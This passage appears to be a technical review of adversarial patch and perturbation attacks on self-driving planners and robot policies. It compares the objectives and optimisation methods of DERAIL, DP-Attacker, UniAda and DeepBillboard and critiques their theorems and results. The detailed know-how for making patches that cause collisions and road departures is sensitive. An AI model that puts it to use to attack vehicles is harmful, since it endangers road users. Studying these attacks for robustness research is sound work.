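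A high training loss doesn't necessarily mean dangerous driving. If the human driver passed a parked lorry on the left and the altered image makes the planner pass it on the right, the trajectory error is large even if the manoeuvre is safe. The loss also rises when the network mislocates a distant car that doesn't affect the route.

The need for labels is a bigger obstacle for per-frame attacks than for patches, because someone altering the camera feed of a moving car can't know where a human driver would go over the next four seconds. A patch is prepared in advance from recordings, which may come with labels.

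### Shifting the image features

Another objective ignores the trajectory and tries to make the image encoder's output as different as possible from what it was:

H = w₁·‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ − w₂·cos(φ(x′), φ(x))

φ(x) stands for the features of the unaltered image, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The first part is the distance between the two sets of features. The second is the cosine of the angle between them, which falls as they point in more different directions. This needs no labels, because the unaltered image provides the reference.

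In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a feature objective to make universal patches against robots that follow natural-language instructions. They wanted a patch made on one model to work on others, and targeting features makes sense if different models represent images in similar ways. They found that a single linear map from one model's features to another's explained about 65% of the variation. If such a map A is accurate to within a small error e, a feature shift of size d in the first model produces a shift of at least σ·d − e in the second, where σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector.

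The objective adds a contrastive term to the distance. This term is large when an altered image's features are no closer to those of its original than other altered images' features are. Two further terms draw the model's attention to the patch and weaken the match between the image and the instruction.

The weakness of a feature objective is that it doesn't specify the direction of the feature change. A change of size d can reduce a decision margin by up to 2L·d or leave it unchanged.

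### Raising the denoising loss

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, designed an objective for robots controlled by diffusion models. During training, such a network receives a good sequence of actions τ* with random noise n added, along with the camera image, and learns to predict the noise. Their attack, DP-Attacker, makes this prediction worse:

H = E‖ε(τ* + n, k, x′) − n‖²

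Here ε is the network's noise prediction, k is the denoising step, and E averages over random noise and steps. If the network predicts the noise incorrectly, it removes the wrong thing and produces bad actions. In a targeted version, the attacker replaces τ* with a chosen bad action and minimises the prediction error, so that the network treats the bad action as a good one.

A more direct objective is the distance between the robot's actions and good ones, but computing its gradient means working back through every denoising step. Chen and colleagues compared this objective with DP-Attacker's on a simulated arm that lifts a block. Attacks using the direct objective took about 70 seconds each and left the arm's success rate at 100%. DP-Attacker took 1.8 seconds and cut the rate to 62%, and its targeted version cut it to 2%.

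The good actions can come from the robot's own model when the attack runs live. For patches, Chen and colleagues took them from the training recordings.

Bouzidi and colleagues adapted DP-Attacker to driving by switching the planner into training mode and optimising the patch to raise the planner's whole training loss. For DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP this includes the denoising loss at random steps. Unlike the original live attack, this version needs ground-truth labels.

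### Aiming for a chosen movement

An attacker can also specify what the car should do. Wong and colleagues used one objective for stopping and another for steering, both of which the attacker minimises. For agents that output a braking command between 0 and 1, the stopping objective is 1 minus that command. For agents that plan waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ) relative to the car, it is Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²), which is smallest when every waypoint lies where the car already is. The steering objective is

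c₁·(v − v*)² + c₂·(s − s*)²

where v and s are the predicted speed and steering angle, v* and s* are the attacker's targets, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. For waypoint planners, the length of the path stands in for speed and the direction of the waypoints for steering angle. Wong and colleagues added this up over all their collected pictures, with penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring patch pixels.

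Zhang and colleagues asked only for a direction, such as "further right" or "faster". For each control, their attack UniAda minimises

(1/β)·exp(−d·(m(x′) − m(x))/β)

where m is the model's output for that control, d is +1 or −1 for the wanted direction, and β sets how sharply the exponential falls. The reference m(x) is the model's own output for the unaltered image, so this objective doesn't need labels either.

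### DERAIL's three terms

DERAIL describes unsafe driving by the shape of the planned path. For T waypoints, let xₜ be the distance ahead, yₜ the distance to the side, and Δₜ the length of the step from one waypoint to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of three terms:

Forward aggression = (1/T)·Σ xₜ − γ·Σ |yₜ|

Boundary push = (1/T)·Σ |yₜ| + μ·max |yₜ|

Sudden braking = −(1/(T − 1))·Σ Δₜ + λ·Σ (Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁)²

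The forward aggression objective rewards driving far ahead without moving sideways. Boundary push rewards moving sideways, with extra credit for the furthest point. Sudden braking rewards short steps and abrupt changes in step length.

Optimising each term alone would lead to a different path. As an illustration, suppose a car is moving at 5 metres per second, with one waypoint each second and γ, μ and λ all set to 1. The straight path is (5, 0), (10, 0), (15, 0), (20, 0). The swerving path is (5, 0), (9, 3), (13, 6), (17, 9), which keeps the same speed but heads off at an angle. For comparison, a path that stops abruptly is (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 0), (10, 0).

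| Path | Forward aggression | Boundary push | Sudden braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 12.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Swerving | 11 − 18 = −7 | 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 | −5 |
| Stopping | 8.75 | 0 | −1.7 + 25 = 23.3 |

Each term is highest for a different path, so the weights determine which kind of bad driving the patch is optimised to cause. The gradients of forward aggression and boundary push can work against each other, although the paper's appendix describes them as orthogonal. If every waypoint is off to one side or the other and one is further out than the rest, the formulas give an inner product of −γ(1 + μ), which is negative.

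The braking term also rewards sudden acceleration, because it squares the change in step length. For example, steps of 2, 5 and 8 metres score −5 + 18 = 13, far more than a steady 5 metres per second does.

None of the formulas includes other vehicles or the edge of the road, so DERAIL needs no labels for its objective. (It still used the recorded vehicle boxes to place its patches.) Leaving these out also means the objective doesn't distinguish dangerous movements from harmless ones. Five extra metres forward count the same on an empty road as behind a stationary van, though on the empty road they may improve the PDM Score by adding progress.

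Bouzidi and colleagues apply the terms to the softmax relaxation, the score-weighted average of the candidates:

τ̂ = Σ pᵥ·τ⁽ᵛ⁾, with pᵥ = exp(βℓ(v)) / Σⱼ exp(βℓ(j))

Suppose braking behind a van scores 4.1 and ends 10 metres ahead, while keeping speed scores 3.9 and ends 20 metres ahead. With β = 1, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the average path ends at 14.5 metres. Lowering the first score by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 moves the average only to 15 metres, but any further change in the same direction makes the path the planner actually chooses jump from 10 metres to 20. Each candidate contributes to the gradient of the average in proportion to its weight and its distance from the average, so the attack mainly changes the scores of likely candidates that end far from the average.

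The objectives compare as follows in what the attacker needs besides the model and the images.

| Objective | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Training loss | Ground-truth labels |
| Feature shift | Nothing |
| Denoising loss, as Chen and colleagues designed it | Good actions, from the model itself or from recordings |
| Denoising loss, as Bouzidi and colleagues ran it | Ground-truth labels |
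| Chosen speed, angle or direction | A target |
| DERAIL | Nothing |

### Which objective does most damage per frame

Bouzidi and colleagues compared four of these objectives using per-frame perturbations of the front camera's image, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. The table gives the drop in driving score as a percentage of the score without an attack.

| Objective | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
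|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 15.9 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 16.8 |
| Feature shift | −0.1 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| DP-Attacker | 34.2 | 24.3 | 44.7 | 16.4 |
| DERAIL | 60.0 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 39.8 |

DERAIL did the most damage to every planner. On DiffusionDrive, it raised the collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4%, while DP-Attacker raised it to 21.0% and a patch optimised on the training loss raised it to 9.1%.

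The order of the other three depends on the planner. DP-Attacker came second on DiffusionDrive but did about half as much damage to GTRS-DP as the training loss did. The two did almost equal damage to GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, which makes sense because the attacked versions of those planners had no denoising loss to raise.

Shifting the features had no effect on DiffusionDrive, but Chen and colleagues found that successful attacks moved the features of a robot's image encoder much further than random noise did. Both results can hold if a successful attack has to move the features but a large movement in an arbitrary direction seldom changes which candidate is chosen. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that DiffusionDrive's margins are wide enough to withstand undirected changes. If so, the claim that margins are small holds only for changes directed at those margins.

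It is harder to say how much of DERAIL's lead comes from targeting unsafe behaviour. Its terms imitate parts of the PDM Score, which is also used to evaluate the result, while the other objectives were not designed to lower that score. The comparison also lacks an objective that simply pushes the planned path away from the original in any direction, so the advantage could come largely from targeting the path itself instead of features or training errors.

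Bouzidi and colleagues write that DERAIL and DP-Attacker differ only in their objective, but according to their appendix, DP-Attacker also starts from random pixel changes instead of none and runs the planner in training mode. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 26 percentage points on DiffusionDrive, but they mean the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective.

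### Gradient alignment

To explain the gap, Bouzidi and colleagues built a separate objective for collisions and measured the cosine of the angle between its gradient and each attack's gradient. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On two driving logs, the mean cosines were 0.354 and 0.502 for DERAIL, and −0.017 and −0.065 for DP-Attacker.

DERAIL's alignment is strong for an image with over four million values, where two random directions typically have a cosine within 0.001 of zero. This supports the view that DERAIL changes pixels in ways that tend to cause collisions, while DP-Attacker does not.

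The evidence covers only two logs, and the paper doesn't give the formula for the collision objective. If that objective also rewards driving further forward, some of the alignment follows from how the objective is defined. An attack with a cosine near zero can still be harmful, since DP-Attacker caused collisions in about a fifth of DiffusionDrive's scenes.

The appendix also includes a proof that DERAIL's gradient always points towards dangerous paths, but it only describes the behaviour that each term encourages and doesn't derive the inequality. The claim can't hold for every scene, because driving further forward on a clear road brings the car no closer to a collision.

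### What each term contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Bouzidi and colleagues did this for DERAIL's terms, again with per-frame perturbations. These are the resulting collision rates, in percent:

| Terms used | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| All three | 63.3 | 66.5 | 60.8 | 48.7 |
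| Without forward aggression | 40.5 | 53.2 | 44.3 | 17.7 |
| Without boundary push | 46.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| Without sudden braking | 63.9 | 70.9 | 55.7 | 57.0 |

The forward aggression term contributes most to collisions on all four planners. The boundary push term accounts for most of the road departures on DiffusionDrive, where removing it cut the off-road rate from 40.5% to 3.8%. On GTRS-DP, the rate fell from 82.3% to 31.7%. Removing boundary push also reduced collisions on every planner, even though its formula opposes forward aggression. A car pushed sideways can hit vehicles in the next lane.

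Removing the braking term raised collisions on DiffusionDrive, GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense, and lowered them on GTRS-Aug. An increase is to be expected, because a car that slows down is less likely to run into the vehicle ahead. The PDM Score also penalises a needless stop much less than a collision. The attack without the braking term lowered that score more than the full attack did on DiffusionDrive (0.15 against 0.19) and GTRS-Dense (0.32 against 0.38). This contradicts the paper's statement that the full objective consistently does best overall.

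Some of these differences are tiny. All the collision rates are consistent with a test of 79 scenes in which hitting a static object counts as half a collision. If the rates were calculated this way, collisions rise by 0.5 on DiffusionDrive, 3.5 on GTRS-DP and 6.5 on GTRS-Dense, and fall by 4 on GTRS-Aug. The effect of forward aggression is far larger, between 10 and 25 collisions, and is much less likely to be due to chance.

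### Whether the ranking holds for patches

Bouzidi and colleagues computed perturbations separately for each frame in the comparison of objectives, the alignment analysis and the ablation. They compared DERAIL patches only with unaltered images and patches of random colours, so the ranking of objectives for universal patches on these planners is untested.

DERAIL could plausibly keep its lead. The forward aggression objective rewards nearly the same behaviour in every scene, so the gradients from different scenes may well agree and add up. Maximising the training loss pushes the planner away from whatever the human driver did, which changes from scene to scene.

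Boundary push is less suited to a fixed patch. It rewards movement to either side, so scenes where the planner leans left and scenes where it leans right can push the patch's colours in opposite directions. A per-frame perturbation avoids this conflict because it is optimised for only one frame. If this cancelling is common, DERAIL loses one of its main sources of harm when the attacker must use a single image.

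Work on robots shows that other objectives can produce universal patches. Lu and colleagues included feature shifts in a patch objective that worked across several models. Chen and colleagues optimised patches covering about 5% of the image to raise the denoising loss. In a task where an arm moves a can, one such patch cut a simulated robot's success rate from 98% to 16%, while a random patch cut it only to 90%. In the block-lifting task, the same method left the success rate of a robot with the same type of network at 100%.

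Neither study tested its objective against one like DERAIL's, and a robot arm at a table differs a good deal from a car in traffic. But the feature shift that failed completely as a per-frame attack on DiffusionDrive might do better in a patch. A patch isn't limited to faint changes, and one on the back of the vehicle ahead covers the part of the image that matters most for avoiding a collision.

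### Balancing conflicting terms

DERAIL uses the same fixed weights for every planner. UniAda (Zhang et al., 2024; preprint posted in 2026) has two objectives, one for steering and one for acceleration, and adjusts their weights during the optimisation with the aim of making them progress at similar rates.

The method adapts a technique for training networks on several tasks at once. Let Lᵢ be the loss for control i and aᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step, UniAda computes

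- Nᵢ, the average size of the gradient of aᵢ·Lᵢ, which measures how strongly control i is currently shaping the pattern;
- qᵢ, the share of its initial loss that control i still has left, divided by the average share over both controls.

It then changes aᵢ to reduce the gap

|Nᵢ − N̄·qᵢʳ|

where N̄ is the average of the Nᵢ and r sets how strongly the method corrects an imbalance. Suppose steering still has 90% of its initial loss and acceleration only 30%. The average is 60%, so q is 1.5 for steering and 0.5 for acceleration. With r = 1, steering should have a gradient 1.5 times the average size and acceleration one half the average size. If the two are equal at the moment, the weight on steering rises and the weight on acceleration falls.

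In a simulated clip of a car stopping behind a black car, the acceleration error grew early while the steering error stayed small, so the weights shifted towards steering. The finished pattern changed the steering by 18.6 degrees with adaptive weights, compared with 9.6 degrees with equal weights, while the change in speed was almost the same (23.8 and 23.9 km/h respectively).

Zhang and colleagues tested three driving models on 14 clips in total. Adaptive weighting increased the steering and speed errors on all three models, averaged over each model's clips. The largest increase was in speed error on the model tested with real footage, from an average of 1.1 to 11.0 km/h. Attacking steering and speed together also worked better than attacking either alone. On one model, the combined attack changed the steering by 29.2 degrees, compared with 23.7 degrees when only steering was attacked.

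These results come from faint whole-image patterns, each made for one clip, and from models that output steering and acceleration as separate numbers. Turning right and speeding up are compatible goals because a car can do both at once. But DERAIL's forward aggression and boundary push terms place opposite requirements on the same sideways distances, so no choice of weights can satisfy both with one path. Equal progress on each term also doesn't necessarily mean greater harm, because an adaptive scheme would keep optimising the braking term even on planners where that term seems to prevent collisions.

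### The average scene and the hardest scene

Optimising a universal patch also requires a rule for combining scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues average the objective over all the scenes in a log. The alternative is to concentrate on the scene where the patch does least harm, so that it is effective in every scene.

Suppose patch P lowers the driving score by 0.9 in one scene and has no effect in two others, while patch Q lowers it by 0.2 in all three. Optimising for the average drop selects P, with 0.3 against 0.2, but Q has the larger minimum drop, 0.2 against 0. If a drop of 0.2 counts as harm, Q is universal over the three scenes, while P works in only one.

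Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, connected the two rules in one formula. Let Fᵢ(δ) be the attack loss on example i, which is low when the attack succeeds. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that solves

min over δ, max over w: Σ wᵢ·Fᵢ(δ) − (g/2)·Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

where the K weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The inner maximisation moves weight to the examples that resist the attack, and the second sum penalises weights that differ from one another. With g = 0, all the weight goes to the hardest example. As g grows very large, the weights become equal and the problem turns into ordinary averaging. The weights also indicate which examples are hardest to attack.

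On small photographs, this approach improved on the standard attack by an average of 9% to 35%, depending on the setting. UniAda's exponential loss has a similar but milder effect. With β = 1, a frame whose steering has moved one unit in the wanted direction influences the pattern about seven times as much as an equally sensitive frame whose steering has moved three units.

The hardest-scene rule suits driving less well than image classification, where every picture has a label that the attacker can try to change. A car waiting at a red light with nothing nearby may have no harmful path that a patch could trigger, and under this rule the optimisation would focus entirely on that scene. Averaging wastes less of the optimisation on such scenes, but it allows patches like P, which leave most scenes unaffected. If the attacker wants to cause a crash, P may be the more dangerous of the two patches,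 because a drop of 0.9 usually means a collision or a road departure.

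## How one patch is optimised over many scenes

To improve a patch, attackers compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the patch's colours would make the planner's output more or less harmful. If the planner picks from a list of candidate paths, gradients can't be computed directly through the picking step, so attackers use an approximation for that step. They then combine the gradients from many scenes into a single change to the patch.

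### Why picking the top candidate gives no gradient

Suppose a planner has three candidate paths, which end 2 metres to the left of the lane's centre, at the centre, and 2 metres to the right. Their scores are 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5, so the planner returns the centre path. If a change to the patch raises the left score to 1.6 or 1.9, the planner still returns the centre path. At 2.1, the output jumps 2 metres to the left. The slope of the output is therefore zero at every left score except 2.0, where two candidates tie and the slope doesn't exist.

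Mathematicians call this kind of picking argmax. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which proposed a way to train networks with random discrete choices, describes the same slope, which is zero except where the choice switches and the slope is undefined. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, adds that this derivative exists almost everywhere but is uninformative.

The softmax relaxation replaces the chosen path with an average of all the candidate paths, weighted by their scores. With β = 1, the example works out as follows.

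| Left score | Weights (left, centre, right) | End of the average path | End of the chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.27, 0.45, 0.27 | Centre | Centre |
| 1.9 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.24 | 0.24 m left | Centre |
| 2.1 | 0.41, 0.37, 0.22 | 0.37 m left | 2 m left |

The average starts moving as soon as the left score rises, so it tells the attacker that a change is useful long before the planner's choice switches. Its slope with respect to the score of candidate v is

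∂τ̂/∂ℓ(v) = β·pᵥ·(τ⁽ᵛ⁾ − τ̂)

For the left path at the start, this is 1 × 0.274 × 2, or about 0.55 metres per point of score. Only the attacker's calculation uses the average. When Bouzidi and colleagues measure the damage, the planner picks a single candidate as usual.

### How well the average stands in for the choice

A larger β makes the average follow the choice more closely, but it also flattens the slope again. The table shows both effects for the same three candidates.

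| β | Slope at the start, in metres per point of score | End of the average path when the left score is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.37 m left |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.46 m left |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.00 m left |

Bouzidi and colleagues claim that the relaxation's average approaches the chosen path as β grows, that its gradient is never zero for a finite β, and that following this gradient tends to switch the planner to dangerous candidates. The first claim is correct as long as no candidates tie for the top score.

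If an objective rewards sideways movement of the average path, its gradient can be zero even along a change to the patch that makes the planner swerve. For example, a change might raise the left and right scores together from 1.5 to 2.1, which makes the planner swerve 2 metres to one side. The average path stays in the centre throughout the change because the two sides cancel, so the gradient in the direction of that change is zero.

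The average path can also look dangerous when the individual paths are safe. For example, if two paths pass a parked van, one on each side, their average can run straight into it. The claim about dangerous candidates therefore describes a tendency, and the paper supports it with a plausible argument rather than a derivation.

*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related group of methods as replacing the flat gradient with an "informative (but wrong)" one. The description also fits here, because the gradient is exact for the average path but only a guide to what the planner will choose.

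The gradient is a less complete guide for GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, which choose a path by combining several scores, including predictions of collisions and road departures. According to the attack paper's appendix, the average uses only the score for resemblance to human driving. Its gradient therefore shows how to raise that score for a dangerous path, but not how to lower the path's predicted risk of collision. An attack may still disturb the collision score, since all the scores depend on the same image features. However, the results don't show how well the safety scores withstand an attack aimed at them.

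DiffusionDrive refines its candidate paths using the image, so the chosen path shifts slightly as the patch changes and has a gradient with respect to the patch even without the relaxation. That gradient shows how to bend the current path, but not how to make the planner switch to another one.

### What the decision-margin theorem proves

The relaxation gives a direction for changing the patch, but whether the choice switches depends on the decision margin m. A switch requires a change d in the image features of more than m/(2L), where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that any score can change per unit of change in the features. Bouzidi and colleagues treat a change of that size as sufficient as well as necessary, because their proof assumes that both scores move by the full L·d in the harmful directions.

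A small example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose the score for braking is 4.1 + z and the score for keeping speed is 3.9 + z, where z is an image feature that starts at 0. Here L is 1 and m is 0.2, so under the theorem any change above 0.1 makes the car keep its speed. But changing z by 10 gives scores of 14.1 and 13.9, and the car still brakes, as it would after any change to z, because z adds the same amount to both scores.

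Researchers on robust classifiers have long used the same bound to guarantee safety instead. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proved that a classifier's label can't change as long as m ≥ √2·L·d. (The factor is √2 instead of 2 because L there limits the movement of all the scores together, not of each one separately.) *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proved a more general version and showed that no better bound is possible from L alone, because some function switches right at this one. The closest true version of the attack paper's theorem is therefore that some planner with margin m and constant L switches just beyond m/(2L), though a particular planner may not switch there.

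The inequality in the paper's corollary about pixels is also the wrong way round. If K is the most that the features can change per unit of change in the pixels, a switch needs a pixel change of at least m/(2·L·K), not at most this much as the corollary has it. If m is 0.2, L is 1 and K is 100, the minimum is 0.001, or about a quarter of one step on the 255-step colour scale. A smaller change cannot cause a switch, but the bound doesn't show whether a larger one would.

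Bouzidi and colleagues argue that K is very large in deep networks. That would make the region of guaranteed safety tiny, but an attack just outside it could still fail. They also treat their theorem on diffusion planners as evidence that disturbances grow over the denoising steps, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on that growth.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have a small, known Lipschitz constant, points out that without such a constant, a large margin is no evidence of robustness, because a very small change to the input can erase it. The attack paper doesn't report measured margins or Lipschitz constants for the four planners.

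The pixel version of the bound is even weaker for patches. It depends on the largest change to any single pixel, and a patch can change a pixel from black to white, so the bound is the same for a small sticker as for repainting the whole image.

The paper also argues that large vocabularies are more vulnerable because they contain many candidates that score almost as well as the winner. But many of those candidates are presumably near-copies of the same path, and switching between them does no harm. Vulnerability depends on how far the nearest dangerous candidate scores below the winner. GTRS-Dense has the largest vocabulary of the four planners, yet it lost the least in the per-frame attacks. This result doesn't support the paper's argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size either, because the planner's safety scores may explain some of it.

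### One update for all the scenes

With a usable gradient for each scene, the attacker can optimise one patch for all of them. In each scene, the attacker inserts the current patch, runs the planner, and computes how the objective would change with each of the patch's colours. The attacker then averages these gradients over the scenes, moves the colours a little in the direction of the average, and brings any colour that has left the valid range back to the nearest limit. In symbols, with Hₙ for the harm in scene n:

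g = (1/N)·Σ ∇Hₙ(p)

p ← clip(p + step(g), 0, 1)

Suppose that brightening one patch pixel changes the harm at rates of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5 in three scenes. The average is +0.1, so the update brightens the pixel, although darkening it would do more harm in the third scene. Per-frame perturbations avoid this compromise because each is optimised for a single frame, though this is not the only difference between the two procedures that Bouzidi and colleagues use.

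| | Per-frame perturbation | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | A new pattern for every frame | One image for all the scenes of a log |
| Source of each gradient | One frame | Every scene in the log, with the patch randomly transformed |
| Starting point | The unaltered picture | Random colours |
| Limit on colours | Close to the original picture | Any valid colour |
| Size of each step | The same for every pixel | Adapted to each pixel's recent gradients |
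| When the work is done | Again for each new frame | Once, in advance |

The adaptive steps come from Adam, an optimiser that engineers normally use to train networks. It keeps a running average of each colour's gradient and divides that average by the gradient's recent typical size. A colour therefore moves by nearly a full step each time if its gradient keeps the same sign, and barely moves if the sign keeps flipping.

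Bouzidi and colleagues generally update the patch once per pass through a log, after adding up the gradients from all its scenes. At the end, they keep the version of the patch with the highest average objective. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to their faint whole-image pattern, but update it after each small random batch of frames. This gives more updates per pass, each based on a noisier estimate of the gradient. They also clip twice, once to keep the pattern faint and once to keep the altered image's pixel values valid.

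A plain average gives each scene the same weight, but scenes with larger gradients still influence the patch more. A patch on a vehicle 5 metres away fills about four times as many pixels of the planner's input as one at 10 metres, so the gradients with respect to its colours will often be larger. The finished patch may therefore be tuned mostly to close views.

With the softmax relaxation, averaging over scenes can also favour a patch that never changes the planner's choice. Suppose ten scenes all have the three candidates from the earlier example, and the attacker wants the car to move left. Patch A raises the left score to 1.9 in all ten scenes. The average path moves 0.24 metres in each, but the planner's choice never changes. Patch B raises the left score to 2.1 in six scenes, where the car swerves, and has no effect in the other four. Its mean shift over the ten scenes is 0.6 × 0.37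 = 0.22 metres. An attacker who maximises the mean shift would therefore select patch A.

This is one reason a rising objective during optimisation is poor evidence that the patch is dangerous. The driving score has to be calculated from the planner's actual choices, as it is in the attack paper's results.

Averaging also neglects the frames that resist the attack. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which designs clothing patterns that interfere with pedestrian detectors, therefore adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring frames. Consistency between frames may matter for planners too, because a mistake in a single frame may do little harm if the car plans a new path moments later.

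### DeepBillboard and frames that need different colours

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues worked on optimising one image for many views. The steering models they attacked output a number rather than a choice from a list, so the output already has a gradient and needs no relaxation.

They argued that an attack on a single frame would achieve little on the road, because the next frame might correct the steering. Their method, DeepBillboard, therefore looks for one billboard image Δ that causes the largest total steering error over all the frames of a drive past the board:

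max over Δ: Σ L( f(xᵢ + qᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ )

Here f is the steering network, qᵢ projects the billboard image into frame i, Aᵢ is the reference steering angle, and L measures the difference between the network's steering angle and Aᵢ.

The gradients from different frames often favoured different colours at the same point on the board. DeepBillboard reduced these conflicts by using each frame to change at most k pixels, chosen for having the most influence on the steering in that frame. With n frames and m pixels on the board, k had to satisfy n·k < m, so in principle each frame could be used to change a different set of pixels. For a board of 10,000 pixels seen in 50 frames, for example, k had to be less than 200.

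The selected pixels could still overlap. Zhou and colleagues tried three rules for handling overlaps: use the largest proposed change, add the changes together, or use the change with the greatest effect on the overall objective. With the rates of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5 from the earlier example, the largest is +0.6 and the sum is +0.3. Adding always gives the same direction as averaging, whereas taking the largest ignores the other frames. In their tests, neither adding nor taking the largest was clearly better.

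DeepBillboard then tested each combined change by inserting the revised billboard into the frames and recalculating the total steering error. It normally kept the change only if the error had grown, but it occasionally accepted a worse image at random to avoid getting stuck, as in the search method called simulated annealing. Searches that use no gradients are also possible, but Zhou and colleagues remark that simple strategies such as random search hardly improved the objective after a few iterations.

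The paper's own tests cast some doubt on the value of limiting the pixels. On one 80-frame clip, a looser limit usually produced larger steering errors, except in a test on only the first 40 frames, where the billboard looked small. Keeping each frame's pixels separate seems to have helped mainly when there were few pixels to share.

On recorded clips, the average steering error was 41.9 degrees in the worst case. Zhou and colleagues also printed 6-by-4-foot billboards and drove past them on a campus road. They had optimised each image on video from earlier drives past the same spot, so they could compare the expected error with the error on a new drive.

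| Conditions | Intended direction | Expected average error | Average error on the new drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° |

The steering errors were in the intended direction in all six cases, but only 32% to 77% of the expected effect remained. The paper describes the loss as slight in many cases, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Printing, lighting, a different speed and overfitting to the earlier videos could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

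A person drove the car throughout, and the researchers ran the steering network on the video afterwards. The network's steering errors never moved the car, so every frame showed the view from a correctly driven car. The error exceeded 19.8 degrees on about 30% of the 900 frames. The researchers calculated that an error this large would take a car at least a metre off course within a third of a second.

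Zhang and colleagues later criticised DeepBillboard for using the size of the steering error without its sign. The sign matters when one pattern has to work over a whole drive. If a pattern steers the car 10 degrees left in one frame and 10 degrees right in the next, the average size of the error is 10 degrees, but the car roughly keeps its course. In their comparison, DeepBillboard made a model tested on real footage steer the wrong way in three of seven clips.

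The comparison doesn't closely match DeepBillboard's original task, though. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the whole picture with a tight limit on pixel changes, but it was designed for strong colours on a board. Zhou and colleagues also describe setting the direction through the sign of the gradient, and their printed boards did shift the steering in the intended direction. The unsigned error could plausibly explain the three failures, but the comparison doesn't test it separately.

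### What the convergence theorem promises

DeepBillboard came with no proof that its search would find a good image. Bouzidi and colleagues offer a theorem for theirs, which they present as covering both faint universal patterns and physical patches. Let H̄(δ) be the average objective over the scenes for a pattern δ, η the step size, E the number of passes through the scenes, and B the number of scenes in each gradient estimate. The theorem says that the smallest squared gradient reached during the optimisation satisfies

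min ‖∇H̄‖² ≤ O( (H̄* − H̄(δ₀))/(η·E) + η·S·σ²/B )

H̄* is the highest value the objective can reach, δ₀ is the starting pattern, S bounds how fast the gradient can change, and σ² measures the noise in the gradient from a single scene. O(…) omits a constant factor. With suitable η and B, the number of passes needed grows with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the remaining gradient can take sixteen times as many passes.

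Even if the theorem held, it would guarantee little about the patch's quality. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the patch may be the best possible, a mediocre one that no small change improves, or one that has no effect. For example, if a lorry hides the patch in every scene, the gradient is zero from the start, so the initial patch already meets the theorem's condition.

The initial patch can determine which stationary point the search reaches. Zhou and colleagues found that runs starting from different plain colours ended with different average errors. They also shuffled the frames to keep the search from converging early to a patch suited only to the first part of the drive.

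The theorem also doesn't apply to patches as stated, because it assumes that every pixel change stays within the small limit ε used for faint perturbations, while a patch may take any colour. Replacing that limit with the patch's colour range could fix this. The 2019 min-max framework of Wang and colleagues has a comparable theorem that allows any closed, bounded, convex set, including the colour range of a patch, but it too guarantees only a stationary point.

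Measuring progress by the plain gradient is a more serious mistake. Suppose the patch is a single pixel with brightness p between 0 and 1, and the harm is H = 0.3p. The harm is greatest at the brightness limit, p = 1, but the gradient is 0.3 everywhere, so the squared gradient stays at 0.09 however long the optimisation runs. Under the theorem, it would have to shrink towards zero. The example meets all the theorem's conditions once the brightness range is shifted to centre on zero, so the theorem is false as stated.

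The usual remedy is to measure the step that remains after clipping:

G(p) = ( clip(p + α·∇H(p), 0, 1) − p ) / α

where α is a step size. At p = 1, clipping cancels the whole step and G is zero, as it should be at the best point. At p = 0.5 with α = 1, the pixel can move to 0.8, and G is 0.3. This isn't a rare technicality for patches, because any colour that the optimisation drives to full brightness or full darkness can keep a nonzero gradient.

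The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes gradually as the pattern changes. DERAIL's objective breaks this condition because the boundary push term uses the absolute value of the sideways distance, and its slope flips between −1 and +1 when the path crosses the car's line. Many image networks also contain units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, which adds more sudden changes of slope.

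Finally, the guarantee covers only the smallest gradient seen during the optimisation. Bouzidi and colleagues save the patch with the highest average objective, which may come from a different pass.

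## What universal patches have achieved in tests

Driving scores are needed to show whether a finished patch makes a planner drive dangerously, because the convergence theorem doesn't establish this. Bouzidi and colleagues scored each of their four planners with unaltered images, with a patch of random colours on a nearby vehicle, and with a patch optimised for that planner. They did this on a single log and then on half of the benchmark's logs.

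### Results across the logs

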